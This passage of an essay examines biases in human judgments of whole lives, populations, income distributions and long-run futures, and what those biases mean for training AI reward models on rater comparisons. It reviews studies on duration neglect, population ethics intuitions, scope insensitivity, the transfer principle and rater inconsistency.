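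Joint evaluation also distorts judgments, because it draws attention to whatever differs between the options. In *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, Schkade and Kahneman (1998) had students in the Midwest and Southern California rate either their own satisfaction with life or that of someone similar to themselves in one of the two regions. Students in both regions were about equally satisfied, but those who rated someone else expected Californians to be more satisfied. People comparing the two regions think about the weather, which matters less to someone who lives there and has everyday concerns such as exams. A rater who compares two plans for the nurse, one of which moves her to the coast, could make the same mistake.

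Reward models learn from side-by-side comparisons, but these may not give the developer the benefits of joint evaluation. Hsee's students could see that one set contained everything in the other. Two plans for the nurse will normally differ in dozens of ways, and neither will contain the other, so a rater who averages has no obvious reason to stop.

### Asking people to stand by it, and asking in other words

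A developer could also point out to raters when their scores seem to conflict. She might tell one, "You gave the longer life a lower score, but it contains every year of the shorter one and five more that Jen enjoyed. Do you want to change either answer?" If most raters changed their answers, she should not train on the original ones. If most kept their answers and explained why, she would have some evidence that they believe the longer life is worse.

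This test would provide limited evidence, since people can find reasons for nearly anything they have already said. The wording of the question also matters, and two developers could run the test honestly and get opposite answers. Describing the longer life as "every year of the shorter one and five more" encourages people to add up the years, whereas describing it as "a life that peaked at 30 and then tailed off" encourages them to think about its shape.

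Studies of decisions near the end of life provide some indirect evidence. In *It is not a scientific number it is just a feeling*, people deliberated about what matters in care as death approaches and divided 100 points between gains in health and a good death. After thinking about a mother who had wanted to live until her final month, one participant gave a good death 15 points for someone twelve months from death and 80 for someone in their last few days. So some people give more weight to the ending after reflection and can say why. But their reasons concern what a dying person needs at the time, and don't imply that a good last week makes the previous seventy years better.

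The findings on duration were similar in *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states* (2026), which interviewed Australian adults who chose between courses of health with stated durations. Most thought a few final weeks were important because they gave time to say goodbye and put affairs in order. Some gave little weight to the difference between 8 and 10 years, or between 15 and 18. This is partly duration neglect, but some participants reasoned that they would be elderly and probably ill by then. They were again supplying facts that the description left out.

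Rewording a question takes less work than deliberation and can show whether a rating depends on the wording. Asking for a total did not prevent duration neglect in judgments of Jen's life, where people were asked about her total happiness, or in *Mental effort and discomfort* (2018), where people recalled the total effort and discomfort of a demanding mental task. In the 2018 study, the average, peak and end of people's ratings during the task each helped to predict their answers, but the actual total did not.

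Other changes of wording matter a great deal. Rozin and Stellar suspected that a life might get a high rating because it makes a good story. They first asked 30 students how good a story each life was, and the average answers correlated at 0.84 with the other students' ratings of how good the lives were. But the students seemed to take "a good story" to mean one that ends well. When another 38 students rated how engaging each story was and how interesting a film or book it would make, the correlation fell to 0.06. Jose's life with posthumous recognition was rated the most engaging and Jerry's fly-fishing the least, although students rated Jerry's life the second best.

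This is evidence against the suspicion that people had rated the lives as entertainment. It also shows how much a judgment can depend on a phrase, and "which plan is better?" is at least as vague as "how good a story?". Scharbert and colleagues found that the influence of peaks and endings depended on whether the question was global or more specific, so a developer may be able to reduce that influence by asking better questions. If raters give the same judgment under several wordings, she can stop worrying that it depends on one of them. Otherwise, she still has to decide which wording matches what she meant to ask.

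A researcher could use Velleman's two marriages to test whether people judge a life as an organic unity or average its years. The descriptions of the marriages would have the same average, peak, ending and trend. If people still rated them differently, no shortcut based only on how good each year was and the order of the years could explain the difference.

Jose's story comes close to this, because recognition after death leaves every year of his life as it was. But the longer version also ends with more cheerful sentences, and the rating may have risen for that reason alone. One could check this by writing a version in which unrelated good news follows his death, such as his country winning the World Cup. If the rating rose as much with the World Cup win as with the recognition, the students were responding to the tone of the text.

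### The case for weighting the ending

People may still be right to give an ending extra weight. Adding up how each moment feels, as Kahneman does, is easy to accept when judging the experience of holding a hand in cold water, because the pain is nearly all that matters. Using the same method for lives means assuming that their value comes only from how each moment feels, which Velleman and Moore deny. Anyone who calls the James Dean effect an error has to defend that assumption.

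The end of a life often determines what the earlier years achieved. If a chemist works on a vaccine for thirty years, the last few will show whether it protects anyone. A rater who gives those last years more weight may be responding to the project's outcome, which affects the value of all thirty years. Alex's story is like this. But a rater who is responding to the outcome would give the extra weight to the chemist's forties if the vaccine succeeded then.

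*Sleep softly*, an article on ethics and dying, discusses Alfie Evans, a child whom doctors kept alive in intensive care for more than a year with no apparent possibility of improvement. It argues that prolonging a person's dying could be bad even if he feels no pain, and that a longer existence may detract from the value of a life. Adding up the value of a person's experiences could not account for such a loss, because a year without experience adds zero.

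The article compares lives with literature, and the comparison might extend the argument to Jen. Another mediocre chapter can make a novel worse, but we judge the chapter by its effect on a reader, who would have been happier to stop. Jen is living her life rather than reading it, and she enjoys the five years. It would be odd to tell her at 30 that she would be better off without them. The people who rated her life were reading about it, which may be why the ending mattered so much to them.

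Memory could also justify some people's choice of the longer cold-water trial. They will remember the experience for longer than 90 seconds, and a milder memory may be worth 30 more seconds of discomfort. This defence is much weaker for the end of a life, because the person has no time afterwards to enjoy the memory.

None of these arguments justifies the neglect of duration. Someone can think that an anticlimax spoils a life and still think that sixty wonderful years are better than thirty. To defend the equal ratings, they would have to say that Jen lost nothing by dying thirty years earlier, which few people would say about someone they knew. An evaluator trained on these ratings will therefore learn both a defensible judgment about anticlimax and a judgment about duration that is very hard to defend.

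### People's reports on their own lives

For decades, surveys have had people judge their own lives, with questions about how satisfied they are with their "life as a whole these days". These questions cover all parts of a person's current life, such as work, family, health and money. They don't cover the whole length of a life, but they require the same kind of overall judgment.

Schwarz and Strack (1999), in *Reports of Subjective Well-Being*, argue that people have no stored answer to retrieve. They think of some relevant facts, stop when they have enough to answer, and so rely on whatever comes to mind most easily. In one experiment, students reported their satisfaction with life and how often they went on dates. The correlation was -0.12 when the general question came first and 0.66 when the question about dating came first. An experiment on marriage varied the questions further:

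| Order and wording | Correlation of marital and life satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Life first, then marriage | 0.32 |
| Marriage first, then life | 0.67 |
| Job, leisure and marriage first, then life | 0.46 |
| Marriage first, with an introduction that presents the two questions together | 0.18 |
| Marriage first, then "other aspects of your life" | 0.20 |

The first question evidently reminded people of their marriage. Asking about work and leisure as well weakened the reminder. When an introduction announced both questions together, people seem to have left the marriage out because they felt they had already covered it. A researcher could therefore conclude that marriage is most of a good life or a small part of it, depending on how the questionnaire presented the questions.

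In another experiment, people recalled three good or three bad events before rating their lives on a scale from 1 to 11. When the events were recent, those who recalled good ones gave higher ratings than those who recalled bad ones (8.9 compared with 7.1). When the events were at least five years old, those who recalled bad ones gave higher ratings (8.5 compared with 7.5). Schwarz and Strack explain that people treat recent events as part of their present life and use distant ones as a standard to compare it with.

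The experimenters changed only what people were thinking about and did not make the lives more redemptive, although the second result looks like a preference for lives that improve. A developer who saw only the ratings might easily mistake this contrast for an interaction between early hardship and later success.

Critics dispute how far such experiments apply to ordinary surveys. Schwarz and Strack report that when people answer the same question twice within an hour, their answers usually correlate at about 0.40 and never above 0.60. Replication Index, a blog that reviews psychological research, replies that scales with several questions have correlations above 0.8 over a month. It also cites a meta-analysis which found that earlier questions had only a small effect, and that the pattern was inconsistent across studies. Lucas and colleagues, who assessed people repeatedly over up to four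 years, likewise found that salient information had only small effects.

The figures for retest consistency conflict less than they seem to. If one question has a retest correlation of 0.5, and each question's errors are independent, the standard formula for five questions gives

(5 × 0.5) / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 0.83

So single answers can be erratic while the average of several is fairly stable. This overstates the stability of the average, because a bad mood affects all five answers at once. Schwarz and Strack also expect low agreement between answers within a single interview, because people who hear the same question again may assume that the interviewer wants something new and change their answer to be helpful.

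The claim that people mostly improvise their reports of life satisfaction no longer looks right, because their answers are too stable over time. In *Changes in life satisfaction over six years in the general population* (2025), the scores of 4,999 people had a correlation of 0.66 across six years, even though many of their lives must have changed in that time. But an experimenter can still produce large shifts in answers by asking a well-chosen question just before the general one. This matters to AI developers because they also choose what raters see first.

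Stable answers are still compatible with much of Schwarz and Strack's account. They expect some facts to come to mind every time, because people think about them constantly. A woman who always thinks first of her salary will give consistent answers about her life for years, but those answers may leave out most of her life. Consistent answers show that something lasting affects the judgment, which could be the quality of the life, a habit of attention or a cheerful temperament. In the six-year study, people whose satisfaction rose also tended to become more optimistic (0.23) and less anxious (-0.30), but the correlations don't show which change came first.

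Prati and Senik (2022) could check the accuracy of people's memories because they used surveys that had followed people over time. They analysed about 260,000 reports of life satisfaction from more than 60,000 people, and compared how people remembered their lives developing with what they had reported along the way. Happy people remembered more improvement than there had been, and unhappy people exaggerated how much their lives had got worse. These errors matter if the value of a life depends on its shape. A developer who asked retired nurses how their careers had gone might get much the same answers a month later, with the happier nurses still overstating how much their careers had improved.

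## Surveys and experiments in which people judge whole populations and societies

Some plans affect millions of people and even determine who will exist. To score such plans, an evaluator would have to learn from ratings of whole populations and societies. Researchers have collected ratings like these, usually by having people judge descriptions even shorter than the story of Jen's life. Some descriptions say only how many people live in a world and how happy they are.

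### A thousand more people

Population ethics is the branch of philosophy that compares populations of different sizes. Under totalism, a population's value is the sum of its members' happiness, with suffering counting as negative, while under averagism it is their average happiness. Moral philosophers tend to reject averagism because it implies, for example, that adding a slightly less unhappy person to a world of ten extremely unhappy people would improve that world.

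Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, tested whether ordinary people accept such implications. They ran nine experiments with 5,776 people recruited online in the United States. One experiment used a scale from -100, the worst suffering imaginable, through 0, a neutral state, to +100, the best bliss imaginable. Some participants compared two civilizations. Civilization A had 1,000 people at +100. Civilization B had the same, plus another 1,000 people who were less happy but still had lives worth living. The two groups lived too far apart ever to meet. Other participants compared populations at -100, with or without another 1,000 people who suffered somewhat less.

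The researchers told some participants to follow their first gut reaction and others to think long and hard. In these average answers, 1 means a strong preference for the civilization with the better average, 4 means that the two are equally good, and 7 means a strong preference for the one with the better total:

| Level of the extra 1,000 people | Told to answer quickly | Told to reflect |
|---|---|---|
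| +10 | 2.71 | 3.39 |
| +50 | 3.11 | 3.86 |
| +90 | 4.17 | 4.48 |
| -10 | 2.27 | 2.46 |
| -50 | 2.61 | 2.98 |
| -90 | 3.30 | 3.65 |

The most surprising answers are in the last row, where people leaned towards a world with 1,000 more people whose suffering was close to the worst imaginable, even though the first 1,000 would suffer as much as before. Raters treated the extra years in Jen's life and in the terrible lives in much the same way.

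Reflection moved the answers towards totalism. Across the three happy cases, the average rose from 3.33 to 3.91, which is close to indifference. Across the three unhappy cases, it rose only from 2.73 to 3.03, a change that was not statistically significant by itself. The experiment had no group without a prompt, so part of the difference may come from hurrying the other participants. The reflection prompt also warned people not to follow their gut reaction blindly, which may have led some to change their answer just because it was their first one.

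Caviola and colleagues then asked the same people about the additions in the abstract. People said it would be good for new happy people to come into existence even if they were less happy than the current average, and bad for new unhappy people to come into existence even if they suffered less than average. In the happy version, 27% of participants gave averagist answers to the concrete comparisons but a totalist answer to this abstract question, as did 35% in the unhappy version.

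Caviola and colleagues suggest that people judge each population holistically when comparing two, but consider only the new people when asked about adding them. If so, considering only the new people led to the more defensible answer. Defending the holistic answer requires identifying some good that two miserable populations have in combination but that neither has alone. Such a good might exist, but it is hard to think of one. A holistic evaluator trained on the concrete comparisons would nevertheless learn to favour creating the extra sufferers.

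### What raters do with size

People care about totals when averages are equal, and about averages when totals are equal. In one experiment, participants chose between 4,000 people with happiness of +60 and 6,000 with happiness of +40, both totaling 240,000. They clearly preferred the smaller, happier population. Only 47% correctly said that the totals were the same, but those who answered all the check questions correctly showed the same preference.

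When the two principles conflicted, people's answers fell between them. People preferred 100,000 people at +90 to 1,000 at +100, were roughly indifferent when the larger population was at +70, and preferred the smaller one when the larger was at +50. Even when the larger population was a billion people at +50, with 500,000 times the total happiness, people did not prefer it. With the prompt to reflect, the average answer was 3.55, still slightly in favour of the 1,000.

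Caviola and colleagues think people may require a minimum average, somewhere above 50, and that a larger population can't make up for falling below it. Alternatively, participants may not have pictured +50 as a very good life. Of the 622 people recruited for this experiment, 159 failed a question about the meaning of level 0, and 96 of those thought it meant extreme unhappiness, which would put +50 halfway between misery and bliss. The overall pattern was the same after the researchers excluded these people. But participants who correctly remembered that 0 is neutral may still see 50 out of 100 as a low score.

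In a further experiment, everyone within a comparison had the same level of happiness, and the larger population was always ten times the size of the smaller. Here a score above 4 means that people preferred the larger one:

| Type of population | 1,000 or 10,000 | 1 million or 10 million | 1 billion or 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 5.12 | 4.33 | 3.71 |
| Neutral | 4.65 | 3.98 | 3.48 |
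| Unhappy | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.32 |

People preferred a population of 10,000 happy people to one of 1,000, but they preferred one billion happy people to ten billion. When the people were unhappy, the preference for the smaller population grew stronger as the numbers increased. Caviola and colleagues describe people as becoming less sensitive to additional happiness and more sensitive to additional suffering.

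A simpler explanation is that people may just dislike enormous populations, since scores fall from left to right in all three rows, including the neutral one. Compared with neutral populations of the same size, happy ones score higher by 0.47, 0.35 and 0.23, and unhappy ones score lower by 1.61, 1.42 and 1.16, so the effects of happiness and suffering both shrink as populations grow. This comparison is rough, because participants judged the neutral populations last and the scale stops at 1. But it fits the written comments, in which several participants said they were worried about overcrowding, even though the instructions had told them that each civilization had several Earth-like planets and no overpopulation. The researchers had already excluded people who admitted not believing this.

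The form of the question also greatly affected how people weighed happiness against suffering. Participants were asked what share of people would have to be happy for a world to be better than no world at all. When the happiness was like falling in love and the suffering like torture, they said about 76% on average, or about three happy people for each unhappy one. When both feelings were mild and the instructions described them as equally intense, the average was 62%, or about 1.6 to one. People asked about the share of happy time in a life gave nearly the same percentages. This may mean that people imagine a population as one person's life, in which case its size would not affect their judgment.

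In preliminary studies, the same researchers asked what ratio would make people willing to push a button that created such a world, and people demanded more happiness. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* gives an average of roughly 100 to one for such a question. A few extreme answers can produce an average like that, since if 99 people say one to one and the last says 9,901 to one, the average is 100. Still, people may reasonably require more happiness to create a world than to call an existing one good. A developer therefore has to tell raters whether to judge the outcome or the act of bringing it about.

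In *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022 population ethical*, a summary of two commissioned reviews, the reviewer Stijn Bruers expects people's views on adding happy or unhappy people to depend strongly on which populations they can choose between. If he is right, the Bradley-Terry formula is a poor fit for these judgments, because it gives each world one score regardless of which worlds it is compared with. In the same summary, Reinstein calls Caviola et al.'s experiments a strong start but thinks they need follow-up before anyone can be reasonably confident about what the general population believes.

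### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Economists encountered insensitivity to quantity long before psychologists studied population ethics. In contingent valuation, they ask people how much they would pay for something that has no market price, such as the survival of wild animals. The method became important in court after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska in 1989. Exxon hired a team at the Research Triangle Institute to examine the method's accuracy.

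For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues questioned 1,205 shoppers at two malls in Georgia. The shoppers read about ponds of waste oil where migrating waterfowl die, and stated how much their household would pay in higher prices to have the ponds covered with wire nets. One group of about 400 read that the nets would save 2,000 birds, a second group read 20,000, and a third read 200,000. The three groups gave essentially the same answer. Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test. A parallel experiment comparing a programme for small oil spills with one for all spills produced much the same result.

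An evaluator that learned to value saving 2,000 birds and saving 200,000 equally would make poor choices under risk. Suppose one plan is certain to save 2,000 birds and another has a 10% chance of saving 200,000. The second saves 20,000 on average, but the evaluator would score it a tenth as high as the first.

Exxon, which had a stake in the results, sponsored the study, though the researchers say it did not influence their choice of topics or methods. They also excluded 29% of the answers, for example because people gave no figure or objected to paying. Neither the sponsorship nor the exclusions easily explain why the three groups agreed, since all three came from the same malls and the researchers assigned the versions at random.

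Kevin Boyle, a member of the team, pointed out in his foreword to the second edition that each shopper saw only one number, whereas buyers in a market see the alternatives. Seeing one number alone makes it hard to judge whether 20,000 birds is a lot. Boyle cites an experiment by Foster and Mourato in which people were more sensitive to quantity when they could choose among different levels. But showing people both numbers doesn't fully solve the problem, because the participants who compared a billion happy people with ten billion also saw both.

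Other economists disputed the general conclusion, including Richard Carson, who argues in *Contingent Valuation Surveys* that insensitivity to quantity is unlikely to be typical of these surveys. An expert panel set up by the US government had recommended that such surveys show that separate groups give different answers when asked about different quantities, a check known as a scope test. Some later surveys have passed. In Norway, people said they would pay 1,869 kroner to avoid a very large oil spill and 1,086 kroner to avoid a small one. The difference became clearer when the researchers accounted for how likely respondents thought they were to get the protection. People who doubt that a programme will prevent a spill will not pay much more for one that promises to prevent a larger spill.

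The OECD describes contingent valuation as still controversial after thousands of studies, and the economist Jerry Hausman called it "hopeless" in 2012.

People pass a scope test if they pay more for more of a good, but this doesn't show that they pay the right amount more. The right amount need not be proportional, because a household's budget is limited and each extra bird might matter less than the one before. A comment on the LessWrong page *Scope insensitivity* adds that 50 rescued birds might breed until they fill the available habitat, so rescuing thousands would leave few more birds in the long run. These reasons could justify paying less than a hundred times as much for a hundred times as many birds. They would justify paying the same amount only if the shoppers believed something like the breeding theory, and we have no evidence that they did.

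### Ranking distributions of income

Studies of inequality test another kind of judgment about a whole society. Suppose five people earn $10,000, $20,000, $30,000, $40,000 and $50,000, and the government moves $4,000 from the fourth person to the second. They now earn $10,000, $24,000, $30,000, $36,000 and $50,000. Inequality must have fallen according to the principle of transfers, which nearly all standard measures of inequality satisfy, because money went from a richer person to a poorer one without reversing their order.

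The Gini index, the best-known measure, agrees. It is half the average gap between the incomes of two people picked at random, divided by the average income:

G = (sum of |x_i - x_j| over all ordered pairs) / (2n²m)

where n is the number of people, x_i and x_j are two people's incomes and m is the average income. The transfer lowers G from 0.267 to 0.245.

Amiel and Cowell (1992), in *Measurement of Income Inequality*, asked students about such assumptions in a questionnaire with both numerical and verbal questions. Many students rejected the principle of transfers. Some also rejected decomposability, which requires, roughly, that inequality in the whole society rise whenever inequality rises within one group and nothing else changes. Decomposability resembles the separability condition in Debreu's theorem because it lets a researcher judge one part of society without looking at the rest.

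The result held beyond a single class. Amiel and Cowell extended the questionnaire to students in several countries for their 1999 book, and *Empirical research on ethical preferences* (Schokkaert and Tarroux, 2021), a survey of this literature, concludes that a large fraction of participants do not accept the principle. According to *Does the Gini index represent* (2024), people are particularly unlikely to approve of a transfer that doesn't involve anyone at the extremes of the distribution, as in the example above.

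*Measurement of income inequality re-examined* repeated the original questionnaire with 132 students in Poland and interviewed some of them afterwards. The interviews revealed several problems with the method that had led students to answer inconsistently. Some rejections of the principle are therefore probably mistakes, and better questions would reduce them.

But random mistakes should affect all transfers alike, and these rejections are more common for transfers in the middle. Students may have compared only the top and bottom incomes, in which case they would say that inequality has not changed. Or they may have noticed that the poorest person used to earn $10,000 less than the next poorest and now earns $14,000 less. They would then say that inequality has risen, because one person has been left further behind. Only the second explanation involves a value that the principle leaves out.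 A researcher can separate the two by counting how many students answer "the same" and how many answer "more unequal".

The second group might think the transfer makes society better, since a poor person gains, and still deny that it makes society more equal. So a developer who trains a model on ratings of inequality can't assume that those ratings also measure people's views of how good each society is.

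Amiel and Cowell argue in *Distributional Orderings and the Transfer Principle* (1996) that the standard form of the transfer principle may be inappropriate, given how people seem to perceive inequality. This is a reasonable conclusion about the word "inequality", whose meaning depends on how people use it. It is less persuasive as a claim about which society is better, because many people could be using the same mental shortcut when they look at five numbers.

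The five incomes also don't show where the money came from. Schokkaert and Tarroux report that people care a lot about the sources of income differences. One rater may dislike the transfer because she imagines that the fourth person works nights and the second doesn't work, while another may welcome it because she imagines that the fourth person inherited a building and the second is a nurse.

### Utopias and extinction

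Ratings of long-run futures face the same difficulty, because most of the description is missing. In *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky tries to explain why people tend to dislike descriptions of excellent societies. He suggests that these societies sound dull because they lack conflict, and alien because they are far from the status quo. They also sound homogeneous, because it is hard to describe a world in which people live in very different ways, and a single way of life starts to sound totalitarian. His earlier essay, *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, argues that readers find a society hard to picture when writers stress people's freedom to choose, but find more to dislike when writers add concrete details.

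Raters may give a society a low rating because of how it is described, rather than because of the society itself. A paragraph about a festival doesn't imply that everyone has to attend, but it has no space to describe the people who stay at home. A society that would suit many kinds of people could therefore be rated below a worse one that is easier to describe.

Karnofsky also had people rate short descriptions of utopias. The third most popular was about freedom and did not mention happiness, wealth or fulfilment. Raters may value freedom for itself, or they may have read the description, which implied that people could do whatever they wanted, as meaning that people also had the means to do it. To find out which, one would have to add a sentence saying that most people were free but poor.

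*The psychology of existential risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) shows how much people's judgments of extinction can depend on an added sentence. The researchers questioned 2,507 people in three samples, drawn from the British public, the American public and British students, to find out whether they think human extinction is uniquely bad. Extinction is uniquely bad in this sense if the difference between a catastrophe that kills most people and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between no catastrophe and one that kills most people. Researchers who study extinction often think it is, because the survivors of the lesser catastrophe could rebuild, and humanity might then last for millions of years.

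Schubert and colleagues found that people agreed human extinction needs to be prevented but generally didn't consider it uniquely bad. More people considered extinction uniquely bad when the question explicitly prompted them to consider the long-term consequences, when the extinction involved less direct harm, or when it concerned an animal species. People also considered human extinction uniquely bad if it meant giving up a utopian future. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people mostly think about the immediate deaths and suffering.

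Warren, who summarised the study for the British Psychological Society, reports that the researchers see cognitive biases as part of the explanation and think that more careful reflection might help. The effect of the prompt to consider the long term supports this, although the prompt also gives participants a hint about what the experimenters think is important. Mentioning a utopian future, however, changes what humanity would lose, so a consistent person would be expected to answer differently. The original question did not specify which future to imagine, and someone who had imagined one of war and poverty could reasonably think that extinction was no worse than the deaths it involved.

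### Judging a world from a paragraph

A description of a world is therefore an excerpt even when it counts every inhabitant. "1,000 people at +100" says nothing about their friendships, their work or whether they have a government. If raters fill in what is missing, their rating of a description d is roughly

R(d) = sum over all worlds w of P(w given d) × V(w)

where V(w) is the value the rater places on a complete world, and P(w given d) is how likely they think it is that the description refers to that world. Two raters can agree completely on V and still give different ratings because they imagine different things.

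Suppose, with invented numbers, that both raters value a free and rich society at 10, a free and poor one at 2, and an unfree but rich one at 6. A description says only that the society is free. The first rater thinks it is 90% likely to be rich and gives it 9.2. The second thinks it is 30% likely to be rich and gives it 4.4. If the alternative is the unfree but rich society, the first rater will choose the free society and the second will choose the rich one. A reward model trained on their choices would treat this as a conflict of values or as noise, although the raters would have agreed if the description had also said whether the free society was rich.

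Conversely, two raters with different values may choose the same world because each imagines a version they like. The developer would see agreement, and the model would learn to assign high confidence to a choice that the raters would disagree about if someone filled in the details.

A longer description would reduce this problem, but Karnofsky's dilemma suggests that people would also react to irrelevant details in it. Telling people what to assume doesn't always work either, as the worries about overcrowding showed. In the experiment with the extra 1,000 people, 67 participants refused to accept that lives below zero were not worth living. Caviola and colleagues excluded them, which was sensible for testing a theory. These participants may have been thinking of someone like Van Gogh, whose life, the researchers note, many would consider worthwhile despite its unhappiness. But a developer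 who removes all such raters also removes the view that a life's value depends on more than how it feels.

Researchers can check people's memories of pain, or of their own past, against reports made at the time, but they can't check a rating of a world this way. A migrant's comparison of two countries is valuable evidence, but only about one person's place in each. Even if every inhabitant of a world reported how happy they were, someone would still have to decide whether to add or average the reports. No inhabitant could settle that from experience, because a life at +50 feels the same whether a thousand or a billion other people are at +50. People who would exist in only one of two worlds could not compare the two from experience, and nobody would be left to report on extinction.

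A developer can examine the factual guesses behind a rating by asking raters whether they pictured the ten billion people as crowded, or how rich they thought the free society was, and then asking for the rating again with those facts fixed. Contradictions are harder to resolve. For example, raters contradict themselves if they say that creating more sufferers is bad but that the world containing them is the better choice, when the two worlds differ in no other way that matters. The developer can't tell from the ratings which answer to drop, but in this case philosophers have an argument against averagism that doesn't depend on how many raters choose it.

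## Audits of raters: consistency, and how they combine what they see

When people give contradictory answers to two questions about populations, a researcher still has to argue that the questions were about the same thing. It is simpler to ask one question twice. A rater who prefers one of the nurse's plans on Monday and the other on Thursday may have answered carelessly, changed her mind, or never had a settled view. This check doesn't require a correct answer to compare against, so it is one of the few available for judgments of whole lives.

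### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should find out whether raters' answers express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. The paper distinguishes four kinds of answer. A non-attitude comes from a rater who has no view but answers because the task requires it. A constructed preference is one the rater forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. A measurement artifact results from a faulty task or from a rater who didn't read the item properly. A genuine preference reflects what the rater values, even if she hasn't fully made up her mind.

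To tell these apart, they suggest asking the same question later, rewording it, reversing the order of the options, and asking about other items that involve the same value. People without a view should often give a different answer when asked again, and the answers of people who construct their preferences should change with the wording. But if one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can pass every check while answering different questions.

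Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeats in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for AI models' replies. They found 683 pairs in which one person had scored very similar exchanges, and in 136 of them the scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. However, in about half of those 136 pairs the model's replies were not the same, so a rater who scored them differently may have been right to. Only 44 pairs had the same prompt, reply and model. The researchers sorted these 44 by kind:

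| Kind of answer | Pairs | Example | One person's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | "Hello", answered with a friendly greeting | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 |

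The researchers inferred the kind of each inconsistency from the content of the exchange, without asking the raters. They counted a greeting as a non-attitude because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain the scores, so it is unsurprising that they classified all 18 inconsistencies about greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. A score can also depend on what else the rater has just read, since a plain greeting looks better after a reply that made no sense. Because the researchers selected pairs with conflicting scores, the 25 non-attitudes can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are among all answers.

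The reply about Kanye West is the most relevant example for judging lives. A rater can call it balanced or evasive, and the score depends on which word comes to mind. A rater could likewise find a cautious plan for the nurse prudent one day and timid the next.

The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various requests to an AI are, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used it to test the effect of wording. They identified three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent:

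| Subject of both requests | Average rating of each version | Raters who differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of a bank's executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in software | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

For the software requests, many people's ratings moved a long way, but in both directions, so the average barely changed. For the reactor requests, the average fell by 15 points. That drop is an error only if the two reactor requests are equivalent. One is for ways to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other is for ways to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdowns. Both are dangerous, but a rater might picture a saboteur for one and a reckless engineer for the other. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge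 that others might disagree.

### Removing the inconsistent raters

To find out whether inconsistency affects the final verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues gave each rater in PluriHarms an inconsistency ratio. Three AI models sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each theme in which a person had rated at least five requests, the researchers calculated

ratio = (variance of the person's ratings within the theme) / (average variance of equally many of the person's ratings picked at random)

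A ratio near 1 means a person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated requests. A low ratio means the person gives similar ratings to everything in the theme.

The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings that were 13.19 points higher on average than those of the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent raters would raise the overall mean by half that difference, about 6.6 points, though the paper's abstract presents the full 13.19 as the shift.

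The paper also reports that removing inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. The simulation behind this figure repeatedly drew five raters and took a vote, counting a rating above 50 as a vote for harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The 18.6% may be the sum of these two counts (28 of 150 requests), in which case keeping only the consistent raters flipped about 11%. Some of those verdicts would probably have flipped anyway, because a five-person vote on a borderline request can easily change when the pool of raters does. Removing a random half of the raters would show how many.

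A larger problem is that the ratio doesn't measure whether a rater would give the same request the same score twice. For example, the dataset includes two requests about a particular school, one on how it records and shares grades and the other on what personal details it typically keeps about its pupils. A rater who scores them 10 and 70 because the second is more invasive raises her ratio, while a rater who gives 80 to anything that mentions a child's records lowers his. Some of the "consistent" raters may therefore be judging by topic, and if they tend to condemn the whole topic, this would help to explain why the "consistent" raters see more harm.

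A filter like this could remove good raters when the task is to judge wholes. Two life plans can cover the same subjects in similar words and differ only in how the events connect, as Velleman's two marriages do. A developer who dropped raters for scoring similar-looking plans differently would lose the ones who had noticed that difference. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters improves the resulting reward model.

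### Ambivalence and changes of mind

Someone torn between two options may sincerely choose one today and the other next week. If a person chooses A 75% of the time, Ghafouri and colleagues think it can be reasonable to treat that as a weak preference for A and train on it. The varying answers then indicate how close the person finds the choice. In the Bradley-Terry formula, 75% corresponds to a score gap of 1.10, half the gap for 90%.

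Careless raters should sometimes give odd answers even to easy questions, and they would probably answer quickly. Raters who are torn should answer easy questions consistently, but hesitate and vary their answers on close ones.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, collected data that can separate the two. In their larger study, they analysed 52 people who repeatedly decided which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to five respects, such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. Participants made 60 such choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six cases appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their features rearranged to make the repeats harder to recognise.

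On three of the repeated cases, nearly everyone favoured the same patient, and participants made their own usual choice at least 99% of the time. On the three cases that divided participants, they made their own usual choice 86% to 88% of the time. Given how much participants differed from each other, this means that two answers picked at random from one person's answers to a divisive case would conflict roughly a fifth of the time. Of the 52 participants, 47 changed their answer to at least one of the six cases.

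The pattern fits ambivalence much better than carelessness. People took longer over answers that went against their usual choice. In one case, they averaged 13.7 seconds on these answers, compared with 9.1 on the others. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave each feature. In the divisive cases, people were less consistent when their own weights gave the two patients similar scores (the correlation between the gap in scores and consistency was 0.43). The number of features on which the patients differed did not explain much of the inconsistency, since people were nearly perfectly consistent about one pair that differed on all five.

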